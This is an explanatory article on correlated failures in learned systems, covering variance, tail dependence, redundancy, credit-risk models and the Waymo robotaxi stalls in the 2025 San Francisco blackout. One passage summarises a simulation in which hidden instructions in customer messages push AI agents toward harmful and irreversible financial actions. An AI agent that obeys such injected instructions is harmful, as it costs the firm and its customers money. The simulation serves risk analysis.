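# Correlated Failure in Learned Systems under Distribution Shift

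## What correlated failure is and why an average error rate hides it

Correlated failure is the tendency of several systems, or several copies of one system, to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Engineers have studied it for half a century in machinery such as reactor pumps and valves. It is now also a concern in systems that learn from data, such as image classifiers, driverless cars and language models. One company may run thousands of identical copies of such a system, and different companies often train theirs on much the same data.

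Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 driverless taxis, and in each fleet a car stops in the road mid-trip 365 times a year. In the scattered fleet, this happens about once a day, to a different car each time. In the clustered fleet, 350 of the stops happen on one day and the other 15 are spread over the rest of the year. Both fleets average one stop per thousand car-days. A tow crew that can clear ten cars a day could easily keep up with the scattered fleet, but would need five weeks to clear the cars from the clustered fleet's bad day.

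The average error rate is the share of all inputs or decisions on which a system fails. It does not record when the failures happened, so if every stop in the scattered fleet were moved to a single Tuesday, the average would stay the same. Someone who measured the clustered fleet over a period that missed the bad day would find a rate about 24 times lower than the yearly one, and would conclude that this fleet was much safer than the scattered one.

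The same problem arises with agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by taking actions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They therefore run each task several times and score how consistent the outcomes are. The score is highest when every task either always succeeds or always fails. Concentrated failure can be preferable here, because a user who knows which ten tasks in a hundred the agent always gets wrong can give those ten to someone else. The user can't do this with an agent that fails one run in ten on every task. Rabanser and colleagues keep harm out of their overall reliability score, though, because averaging would hide the case of an agent that behaves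 safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

### The basic terms

A *learned system* gets its behaviour from a model fitted to data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. One example is a pedestrian detector fitted to millions of street photographs. An *instance* is one running copy of a system, such as one taxi in a fleet.

*Distribution shift* is a change that makes the inputs a system receives in use differ from those in training or testing. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats it as a change between training and deployment, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. In that example, the images change but the correct answers stay the same, which both works call covariate shift. They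 call it semantic shift when the labels themselves change, as when a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads.

A system's *internal state* is everything inside it, apart from the current input, that affects its output: the weights (the numbers fitted in training), standing instructions, context, memory, and the software that serves the model. For example, a customer-service assistant's internal state changes when its operator rewrites the standing instructions, and the assistant may then answer the same question differently.

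An error rate from a test therefore holds for one mix of inputs and one internal state. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) concludes that any change to a prompt, model or tool may invalidate earlier evidence, so the operator must retest the parts the change affects. This matters for correlation because the evidence can become invalid for every instance at once.

*Independence* is the assumption that one failure does not change the probability of another, so the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Punctures on two taxis, one in Phoenix and one in Atlanta, are nearly independent. A *joint failure* is two or more failures on the same input or in the same period, such as two spelling checkers missing the same misspelt word. Joint failures also happen by chance, so a count of them means little without the number expected. *Picking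 on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate that independence would predict. A ratio of one means that chance accounts for all the joint failures, and a ratio above one means that the systems fail the same people more often than chance would explain. The paper uses a ratio because less accurate systems produce more joint failures by chance, and because very accurate systems can still all fail the same person.

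*Error correlation* measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how much more often two systems fail together than they would if their failures were independent. Two copies of a program that fail on exactly the same inputs have an error correlation of 1. The correlation is 0 when failures are independent and negative when one system tends to fail where the other succeeds. A *common cause* is one condition that raises the chance of failure in many instances, models or inputs at once, such as wet snow that covers the cameras of every car in a city. The *tail* of a distribution of harm is the set of rare, large outcomes at its far end, such as the clustered fleet's one terrible day.

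### Four sources of correlation

A change in the environment can affect many instances of a system at once, even if nothing inside them changes. For example, Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes how a power cut in December 2025 left Waymo's driverless taxis stuck at dark traffic lights. Treating the cars as independent may be a good approximation on an ordinary day but a very poor one during an event like this, when the assumption matters most.

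A change in internal state can do the same even when the outside world hasn't changed. If an operator deploys faulty weights to every user, they all get the same fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this danger at the scale of whole economies, where a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. Internal state also links the steps of a single task. If an agent writes a wrong figure into its memory, each later step that reads the figure starts from the error.

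It can be hard to tell from outside which of these has happened. In spring 2026, more than 100 of the hundreds of robotaxis that Baidu runs in Wuhan stopped, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), police cited a "system malfunction" without elaborating. So many stops in one evening almost certainly had a shared cause, but a bad update, a failed server or a lost network connection would each fit the report, and each needs a different repair.

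Models can fail together even without a distribution shift, because some inputs are hard for all of them. A photograph may be too blurred for anyone to read, or the models may have learned from data with the same gap. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe a small group of qualified applicants, none of whom appears in a training set that several lenders or employers share. Every model built on that set may reject the same qualified person, yet each may still have high overall accuracy because the group is small.

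Cohen and colleagues also ask when retraining would help. If a model got a case wrong because of chance in the training procedure, a new run on the same data may get it right, and several runs are unlikely to all get it wrong. If the data lacked the relevant examples, retraining helps little and more data is needed. They prove that in the worst case the data needed grows at least with the logarithm of the protection wanted, so each further tenfold cut in the chance that all the models fail requires roughly the same number of additional examples. The proof relies on a mathematical construction designed to be difficult, and real gaps may be easier to fill. Still, it shows why five models trained on one dataset may give much less protection than five models that fail independently.

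Lastly, one failure can cause others. When a stopped taxi blocks a narrow street, the taxi behind it has to stop too. This can also happen without any single component appearing to have failed. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and acts on it.

Pan and colleagues list such cascades separately from the failures that agents share because they run on the same model, while nuclear regulators count a cascade among the possible shared causes. Separating them is useful in practice because a barrier between components, such as a check on what the assistant retrieves, can stop a cascade after the first failure. The barrier doesn't help against a common cause, which affects each component directly. Real events often mix the two, as when snow stops ten cars and those cars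 stop fifty more.

### Inputs, instances, models and time

"Correlated" is incomplete until one says what the failures are correlated across.

| Failures cluster across | What one compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One system's errors on many inputs | A vision model misreads most night-time pictures |
| Instances | Copies of one system in the same period | 350 taxis stop on one day |
| Different models | Separately built models on the same input | Two companies' language models give the same wrong answer |
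| Time | One system's errors at successive moments | An agent's early mistake spoils its later steps |

If a fleet owner buys half the cars from a second supplier, a single faulty update can no longer stop them all. But the second supplier reduces shared failures on hard inputs only to the extent that the two suppliers' models fail on different inputs, and buying from different companies does not guarantee that. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so counting providers can overstate the diversity of a group of models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other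 than two weak models from the same company. The simulations leave out many features of real markets that could strengthen or weaken this effect.

Failures can count as joint even if they happen at different times. If a power plant needs at least one of two backup generators for a day, and one breaks down at three in the morning and the other at noon, the plant has no backup from noon. The relevant period is how long the system has to keep working, or how long it takes to recover. For the clustered taxi fleet, that would be the five weeks of towing. If a second bad day came in the third week, most of the first day's cars would still be in the road.

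### From reactor safety to algorithmic monoculture

Concern about correlated failure began with redundant equipment. Suppose an engineer installs two pumps where one is needed, and each fails once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together only once in a million demands. A common cause makes joint failure more likely. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, an assessment of accident risks at American nuclear power plants, used the term "common-mode failure" for multiple dependent failures that result from a single initiating cause. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, a 2018 report from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this history. Later analysts distinguished more types of dependency and reserved *common-cause failure* for the case in which several redundant components fail through a shared cause within the time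 the plant needs them.

According to the NRC, such a failure needs a root cause and a coupling factor that exposes several components to it. The coupling factor may be a common design, maintenance crew or environment. The components can fail in different ways. In the NRC's example, poor control of procedures leaves one valve with a wrongly set switch and could leave its twin with badly installed packing. An inspector who finds the second valve's switch set correctly has therefore not shown that the valve is safe.

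There has never been agreement on exactly what counts as a common-cause failure. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that the term means different things to different people. It also reports that such failures have occurred in virtually all complex technological systems that rely on redundancy.

For learned systems the coupling factor is often the model itself, and it can couple failures more tightly than anything in a reactor. Two pumps from one factory differ slightly in their castings and wear, whereas instances of a model with the same weights, context and input will tend to do the same thing. Their outputs can still diverge because of built-in randomness or tiny rounding differences. Pan and colleagues, who apply reliability engineering methods to AI, cite experiments in which failures of agents running on the same model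 were so strongly correlated that one could not simply multiply the agents' separate reliabilities.

A second line of thought came from the study of decisions about people. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use *algorithmic monoculture* to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. "Monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a crop of one variety, and computer security researchers had borrowed the comparison earlier. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can do harm even without the obvious worry, a shock that makes the shared algorithm fail everywhere.

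In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. When both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the next candidate on the same ranking, errors included, though a fresh ranking could have found a better one. Under certain conditions, each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does. Yet both would make better hires on average if both used their own judgement, so the algorithm's accuracy for one firm does not determine how well it works for two.

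Bommasani and colleagues widened the term to cover systems that are merely similar because they share components such as training data. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made the same people fail everywhere. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how the model was adapted. Researchers dispute how much harm monoculture does, and Raghavan himself has since argued that it is less problematic than its critics suppose (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*).

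The reactor engineer worries that the backup will fail along with the thing it backs up, and the critic of monoculture worries that one applicant will face the same mistake everywhere they apply. In both cases someone is relying on a second chance, and an average over all pumps or all applicants cannot show whether that chance is real. When nobody relies on a second chance, the average can be enough. If every stopped taxi costs the same to retrieve on any day, the two fleets have the same total retrieval cost, and the average is all the accountant needs. Whether the pattern of failures matters more than their average number depends largely on how fast the harm grows as more things fail together.

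## How correlation changes expected harm and the worst outcomes

Suppose a company runs n instances of a system, and each one fails on a given day with probability p. Let K be the number that fail that day. The expected value of K, meaning its long-run average, is

E[K] = np.

The average total harm is the sum of the average harms from each system, even when their failures are correlated. This is why the scattered and clustered taxi fleets could have the same average.

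What correlation changes is the variance, which is the average squared distance of K from its mean. Each instance contributes p(1−p) to it. Each pair of instances also contributes a covariance, and if every pair has the same error correlation ρ, that covariance is ρp(1−p). Counting each pair in both orders gives n(n−1) of them, so

Var(K) = np(1−p) + n(n−1)ρp(1−p) = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ].

Under independence the square bracket equals 1. With 1,000 instances and an error correlation of 0.01, it is about 11. Such a small correlation has this large an effect because 1,000 instances form almost half a million pairs, although an engineer comparing just two instances might reasonably ignore it.

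Adding instances doesn't remove the effect of correlation. If failures are independent, the fraction of the fleet that fails on a given day approaches p as the fleet grows. If ρ is positive, the variance of that fraction never drops below ρp(1−p), however large the fleet. A large fleet also can't rely on negative correlation to make its failures offset one another. Because variance can't be negative, the common correlation among 1,000 instances can't be lower than about −0.001.

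### Two invented systems with the same average

In an invented example, a thousand clinics each run a copy of a program that sorts incoming scans by urgency. A copy fails on a given day if it misses an urgent scan, and failures do not carry over to the next day. In system A, copies fail independently, each with probability 0.001. In system B, the probability is 0.0005 on ordinary days but 0.5 on one day in 1,000, perhaps because a scanner manufacturer changed its image processing overnight.

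| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a copy fails on an ordinary day | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Chance that it fails on the one bad day in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Average failures a day | about 1 | about 1 |
| Error correlation between two copies | 0 | about 0.25 |
| Days with no failures at all | 37% | 61% |
| Chance of 100 or more failures in a day | negligible | about 0.001 |
| Chance of at least one such day in ten years | negligible | about 97% |
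| Expected harm if harm is K² | about 2 | about 251 |

On 999 days out of 1,000, system B has half as many failures as system A on average. On the remaining day, about 500 of its copies fail. The probability of at least 100 failures in a day is below 10^-150 for system A. For system B it is about 0.001, the probability of a bad day, because a bad day almost always brings at least 100 failures. Over ten years, or about 3,650 days, the chance that system B has no bad days is 0.999^3650, or about 3%.

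As with the clustered taxi fleet, a trial could easily miss the bad day, since a one-year trial of system B would have a 69% chance of not including one. The clinics would then find no correlation in their records, because B's copies fail independently of each other on ordinary days. They also fail independently on a bad day, when each has a 50% chance of failing. The correlation of 0.25 comes entirely from the difference in failure rates between the two kinds of day.

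### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

If every missed scan adds the same amount of harm, as each taxi retrieval did, expected harm is that amount times E[K], whatever the correlation. Suppose instead that harm comes from waiting, because one specialist team rechecks the missed scans one after another. If each recheck takes one unit of time, the total waiting time for K scans is 1 + 2 + … + K, or roughly half of K², so doubling the number of failures roughly quadruples the waiting.

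If harm is K², its expected value is

E[K²] = Var(K) + (E[K])²,

so the variance adds directly to expected harm. For system A this is about 1 + 1 = 2, and for system B about 250 + 1 = 251. A and B have practically the same average failure rate, and B does more than a hundred times as much expected harm.

Squared harm is one example of a convex harm function, in which each further failure adds at least as much harm as the one before. For any such function, when a common cause raises or lowers every instance's failure probability together, expected harm is at least as high as it would be under independence at the same average rate. Moving failures from many ordinary days onto one bad day adds at least as much harm on the bad day as it removes from the others. For example, suppose the team can recheck ten scans a day without any harm and only the excess counts. A's expected excess is then about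 one scan in a hundred million days, while B's is about 0.49 scans a day, nearly half of all its failures.

Harm can also be convex because the condition that causes more failures makes each failure worse. *Dependent Defaults and Losses with Factor Copula Models* (2016) models 125 borrowers whose defaults each cost the lender either everything or nothing, and half on average. If the size of each loss doesn't depend on the economy, expected total loss rises linearly with the number of defaults. If the same economic factor affects both the number of defaults and the size of each loss, the expected loss per default rises with the number of defaults, until nearly every default is a complete loss. Something similar could happen at the clinics if the change in image processing that made the program miss more scans also shifted its misses toward more serious cases.

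Expected harm still averages the bad days with the good ones, so risk managers also use *expected shortfall*, or conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome over the worst x% of days. Over their worst 0.1% of days, system A averages about six failures and system B averages 500.

The average over the worst 0.1% of days has to be calculated over all days together. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) includes a proof that averaging the tails of separate contexts never gives more than the overall tail, and gives less when performance varies between contexts. In system B, the worst 0.1% of ordinary days average about four failures, and the worst 0.1% of shift days about 550. Weighting these two figures by how often each kind of day occurs gives slightly under five, so a safety team that assessed each condition carefully and then averaged the results would underestimate the overall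 tail by a factor of 100.

### Backups that fail with what they back up

Redundancy is a case of convex harm in which the first failure costs nothing and the second costs everything. If each of two components fails with probability p and their error correlation is ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1−p).

For p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the probability that both components fail is about 0.0001, roughly 100 times the one in a million expected if failures were independent. Adding the second component therefore makes failure about ten times rarer, rather than a thousand times rarer.

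Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the backup fails once the first component has failed, p + ρ(1−p). This chance is never less than ρ, so with ρ = 0.1 a backup can't cut failures by more than a factor of ten, however good the components are. If both components become ten times more reliable and ρ stays the same, joint failures become only about ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer under independence. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that even programs written by separate teams can be expected to fail together when some inputs are harder than others.

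*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes a real pair of power distribution lines that had 11 failures in 12 years, three of which took out both lines. Each line failed about 0.58 times a year on average. If the failures had been independent and each outage had lasted a day (an assumption made here for the arithmetic), outages on the two lines would have overlapped about once every 500 years. Three events are few, but double failures usually make up 10% to 20% of the total in national statistics, so this pair was not extremely unusual.

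Learned systems can have far higher correlations. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks to two agents that ran on the same language model. One agent failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both agents would be expected to fail on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%, an error correlation of 0.92. The second agent received the first one's output, so it may have inherited some of its errors. But failures were also correlated in setups where the agents never saw each other's work.

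Joint failures there were only 2.5 times as frequent as they would have been under independence, despite the extreme correlation, because both agents failed so often. The formula gives a ratio of 1 + ρ(1−p)/p, which grows as p shrinks. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the same correlation would multiply joint failures by more than 900. The independence assumption therefore causes the largest relative errors for highly reliable components, whose joint failures testers are also least likely to see.

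With three or more components, failure rates and pairwise correlations no longer determine the probability that all of them fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct a case in which each of three components succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The chance that all three fail could be anywhere from 13% to 27%. Choosing a number within that range requires an assumption about where the correlation comes from.

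### The one-factor model from credit risk

Banks have long had to make such an assumption about loans. A bank with 100,000 borrowers can survive the usual trickle of defaults, and what threatens it is the year in which many borrowers default at once. The standard simple model gives each borrower i a hidden score,

Zᵢ = √R · F + √(1−R) · εᵢ.

F is a factor common to all borrowers, usually interpreted as the state of the economy, and εᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both are normally distributed. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets so that the average default probability is p. R, the *latent correlation*, determines how much of each score comes from F. Once F is known, borrowers default independently of one another. System B has the same structure, but with only two conditions, good and bad, instead of a continuous range.

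The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out how bank regulators use the model. They ask what the default probability becomes when F takes a value so bad that it occurs once in a thousand years:

p in the bad year = N[(G(p) + √R · G(0.999)) / √(1−R)].

Here N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a score into a probability, and G is its inverse. For loans to large companies, the regulators set R between 12% and 24%. The safest borrowers get the higher values, because their troubles are more likely to come from the general economy than from their own affairs. For a borrower with p = 0.001, R is about 23%, and the formula gives a default probability of about 3.4% in the bad year, 34 times the average. In a very large portfolio of such borrowers, individual luck cancels out, so about 3.4% would default that year.

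The Basel Committee also compares two stylised portfolios with the same average loss. Losses on the large-company portfolio have high peaks because its borrowers depend on the same economy, while losses on the retail portfolio stay close to the average. Banks cover expected losses as a running cost, through interest rates and provisions, and hold capital against the peaks. The Basel Committee's chapter on the *IRB approach*, in force since 2022, keeps this division. It also requires banks to multiply the correlation by 1.25 for loans to large regulated financial institutions and to unregulated ones of any size, so they must hold more capital against such a loan even if the borrower is no more likely to default.

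For a fleet of learned systems, F would stand for whatever the instances share on a given day, such as the weather, the power supply or the model version. Values of R can't be used directly as values of ρ, because R is the correlation between the hidden scores, while ρ is the correlation between the failures themselves. With p = 0.001, an R of 0.3 gives a ρ of only about 0.014. Even so, after one borrower defaults, a second borrower's chance of defaulting is about 1.5%, or 15 times its average.

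Frey and McNeil argue that a portfolio's total loss depends at least as much on how a model links defaults as on the default probabilities it assigns to individual borrowers. Fleet operators usually put much more effort into estimating p, the probability that a single system fails, than into estimating how failures are linked.

### Tail dependence

The normal distribution in the one-factor model implies a strong assumption about extremes. When one score falls below a very low threshold, there is some probability that a second score has too. As the threshold gets lower, this probability approaches a limit called the *coefficient of tail dependence*. If the limit is above zero, extreme events still occur together however extreme they get.

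With normally distributed scores, the limit is zero for every R below 1. The scores can still be dependent, as *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out, and joint extremes remain more common than they would be if the scores were independent. But the link between failures weakens as they become rarer. *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) notes that regulators who use the Basel formula implicitly accept this for the worst years. It compares the formula's normal copula with a *t-copula*, which does have tail dependence. (A copula describes mathematically how quantities depend on one another, separate from how each behaves alone.) To build a t-copula, a modeller divides all the normal scores by the same random number. When that number is small, it pushes all the scores towards their extremes at once. The latent correlation is unchanged,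 but the chance of a mass default can be much higher.

*The Underlying Dynamics of Credit Correlations* (2010) compares how the correlation between defaults changes as defaults become rarer in four models with the same latent correlation of 0.3. Under the t-copula, it settles at a positive number. In another model, the common factor has a fatter tail of bad outcomes than the borrower-specific factors. The correlation in that model rises again for very rare defaults and should approach 1, because an extremely bad score almost always comes from the common factor, which affects every borrower.

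Two variations on the clinics show the same problem without any hidden scores. Both have 1,000 copies and average one failure a day. In the first, copies fail only on one day in 50, when each fails with probability 0.05. In the second, all copies fail on one day in 20,000, and on every other day each fails with probability 0.00095. Both systems have an error correlation of about 0.05 and an expected K² of about 51, but a typical bad day brings 50 failures in the first and 1,000 in the second.

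In the second system, every copy is certain to fail under shift, yet ρ is only 0.05 because it is an average over all days. When a shift makes every copy fail, ρ is roughly the share of all failures that happen during the shift, which here is 5%. Making the shift rarer would lower ρ further but would not reduce the harm on the day it occurs. The shift comes about once every 20,000 days, or 55 years, so the clinics would probably never see one in testing.

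*Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) calls linear correlation a natural measure of dependence for risks that follow a normal distribution or one of similar shape. A fleet that works almost perfectly until every instance fails at once has a failure distribution very far from that shape. For such a fleet, the fraction of instances that would fail under a named shift and the frequency of that shift are more useful than the linear correlation ρ.

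### Harm over months

So far we have treated each day as independent, but a change in image processing would persist until someone noticed and corrected it. Suppose that system B's bad days come in runs of ten, and that a run begins once in 10,000 days on average. The average failure rate stays the same, but the chance of at least one bad day in ten years falls from 97% to about 31%.

A run of ten bad days does more damage than ten separate bad days. Suppose the specialist team can recheck 100 scans a day. After a single bad day with 500 missed scans, 400 are still waiting that evening, then 300, 200, 100 and none on the following evenings. Adding these up gives 1,000 scan-days of waiting, or 10,000 for ten separate bad days. In a ten-day run, the backlog grows by 400 a day to 4,000 and takes another 40 days to clear. The total is 100,000 scan-days, ten times as much waiting for the same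 5,000 failures.

Suppose a patient suffers permanent harm if the team takes more than two days to reach the scan, and the team works through the scans in order of arrival. System A practically never injures anyone this way. After a single bad day, the team reaches 300 patients in time and 200 too late, so ten separate bad days produce 2,000 late patients. If the ten bad days are consecutive, the team reaches 300 patients in time, all from the first day, and 4,700 too late. Correlation increases the harm here because the team can prevent injury only within two days and can't review all the scans in that time. If every missed scan caused permanent injury however quickly the team worked, the expected number of injuries would depend only on the average rate of missed scans, even though the harm would still be irreversible.

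Clustered failures can also exhaust a firm's cash. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates businesses that use AI agents, and treats several serious task failures within one cycle as a strain on cash that can bankrupt a firm with small reserves. The firm might have paid for the same failures out of revenue had they been spread over several years. Without insurance, a firm that closes in a bad year can't use later good years to offset its losses. Insurance can keep the firm solvent by changing who bears the loss and when, though the failures still happen.

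Financial reserves also help only when money can make good the loss. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argue that AI agents differ from bank loans in this respect. A bank can replace a lost dollar, but nobody can retrieve a customer database once a thief has copied it.

### A simulated change of regime

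Nagaraj and Lee also simulate how several things can go wrong together within a single task. They model 500,000 customer sessions in which an AI agent takes up to 12 consequential steps. In 3% of sessions, an attack, which might be instructions hidden in a customer's message, raises the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step. The share of damage the firm can recover falls from 85% to 25%, and each harmful action reaches 2.5 times as far. Over 12 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action rises from about 5% to 91%. The simulation also includes irreversible payments with a median size of $80,000, which become 20 times more likely under attack.

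The expected loss in the simulation is $1,775 a session. Averaging the probability, severity and reach over all sessions and multiplying the three averages gives only $838. This estimate is too low because recovery is worst in the sessions where harm is most likely, and averaging each factor separately ignores that correlation.

The expected loss is only about twice the naive estimate, but the largest losses are much further from it. One session in 100 loses more than $16,764, and one in 1,000 loses more than $373,084, which is 210 times the expected loss. Attacks cause the losses in 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

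The calculation shows that multiplying averages can give a badly wrong result even when every average is exactly right. Nagaraj and Lee chose the model's numbers for illustration and did not calibrate them to any real deployment, so the $1,775 is not a prediction about an actual agent.

These figures reflect dependence between the probability, severity and reach of harm within one session. Correlation between sessions is separate and barely affects the possible loss from a single session. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the parameter for between-session correlation from 0.55 to 0.80, with safeguards in place, harm per session stayed within every limit they had set.

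Correlation greatly increases the reserve a fleet of agents needs. In one calculation, a single agent needs the equivalent of a $2,245 reserve against recoverable losses at the one-in-100 level. Pooling 256 independent agents reduces this to $153 each, not far above the expected loss of $59. If the 256 agents share a base model, each needs $782. Pooling still helps, but the reserve is about five times that of the independent fleet, and the variance formula implies that adding more agents wouldn't close the gap.

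Reserves do not help with irreversible payments, so the firm has to stop them before they go out. In the simulation, such a payment still gets past human review in about 0.066% of sessions, which would mean roughly 660 irreversible losses a year at a million sessions a year. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the firm should remove the agent's ability to make these payments. They assume in their formal proof that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, although review stops some in their simulation. A reader who expects much better review therefore has reason to doubt the general claim, but review would still need a very low miss rate at that volume.

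### When average rates are enough

For many systems, focusing on the worst cases is a distraction, because they are largely guesswork, while average failure rates can be measured. If each failure costs a fixed amount, someone can repair it at any time, and the owner can easily afford the worst day, then the average rate gives the expected cost and the owner needs to know little else. A shop whose program sometimes recommends the wrong product meets these conditions.

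Correlation can also reduce harm. If the clinics' specialist team charged one fixed fee for any day with at least one failure, the clinics would pay it on 63% of days with system A and only 39% with system B. Further failures on the same day would add nothing to the fee, so concentrating failures on fewer days would lower the total.

The objection is weaker where harm is convex, because relying on the average failure rate can then lead makers to choose the wrong improvement. Suppose system B's makers eliminate every failure on ordinary days. The average failure rate halves, but expected K² falls by only about 0.3%. If they instead make the bad day half as frequent, the average falls by only a quarter, but expected K² falls by half. Judging by the average, they would choose the first improvement, even though it barely reduces the expected harm to patients.

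Positive correlation also helps where every part must succeed. Take a chain of ten components that each work 99% of the time. If their failures are independent, the whole chain works about 90% of the time. If they always fail together, it works 99% of the time, because ten failures on one occasion spoil one run and ten failures on separate occasions spoil ten. For two components, the gain over the independent figure is exactly the covariance, the same quantity that a redundant pair loses. (Errors that one step of a long task passes to the next are a different matter, since the first error then causes the others.)

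The two agents that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested show how correlation can help or hurt. Given their separate success rates, both would have succeeded on 38% of tasks if their failures were independent, but both succeeded on 60%. A company that needed each agent to do its part of a job would therefore do much better than it had calculated by assuming independence. But the second agent would rarely catch the first one's mistakes, because it also failed on more than nine in ten of the tasks the first agent failed.

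## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, and its cars got through thousands of them that day, but the company had not planned for so many cars to need human help at once.

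### From the first dark signals to the suspension

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, the rule human drivers learn. When the software isn't certain that the car should go, it sends a request to a remote assistant, a person who can confirm that it is safe to proceed but does not steer the car. The car stays where it is until the assistant answers. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post the company published three days after the outage.

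Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some traffic signals were dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to call cars back because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for assistance rose well above normal, the assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or return them to the depot.

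*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes trouble both before and after that hour. The first firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it so that other crews could get in. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it. Another car delayed a fire crew on its way to a burning building. According to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire truck. Reports of stuck cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, since stopping the ride service does not by itself clear the streets.

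### What the published numbers count

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. According to the filing, 829 cars were in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The ratio of these stops to the 7,000 crossings, more than one in five, is not the rate at which the cars failed at dark signals.

The counts of crossings and stops cannot be used to calculate a failure rate per dark signal. A car that waited five minutes at a dark signal and then drove on could appear in both counts, and another car may have stopped in a jam that had nothing to do with a dark signal. Calculating the rate would require the number of times a car arrived at a dark signal and the number of those arrivals that ended in a long wait, neither of which Waymo has published.

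The 1,593 figure is also a count of stops, not cars, an average of nearly two per car in the area. In its summary of a city hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as were there.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, someone had to retrieve the car manually. SFMTA traced 42 separate incidents reported between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked the city's buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency considers these counts far too low because its staff put running the service ahead of writing reports.

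The effect on traffic depends on how many cars were stopped at the same time, which can't be determined from the published total of 1,593 stops. If each stop had lasted two minutes and the stops had been spread evenly over eleven hours, about five cars would have been standing at any time. If 1,000 of the stops had fallen within one hour and lasted 15 minutes each, there would have been about 250 during that hour.

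Waymo has the data that would settle this but has kept most of it confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that on 9 January the company's representative refused to tell the Commission how many cars had stalled or when, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the 1,593 stops three weeks later. At the city hearing on 2 March, its representatives still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote assistants it had per car, or when it would have more capacity.

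### A fallback sized for ordinary days

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The number on duty on 20 December 2025 may have been different. One assistant for every 43 cars, the ratio in February, can be plenty if the cars rarely need help and need it at unrelated times.

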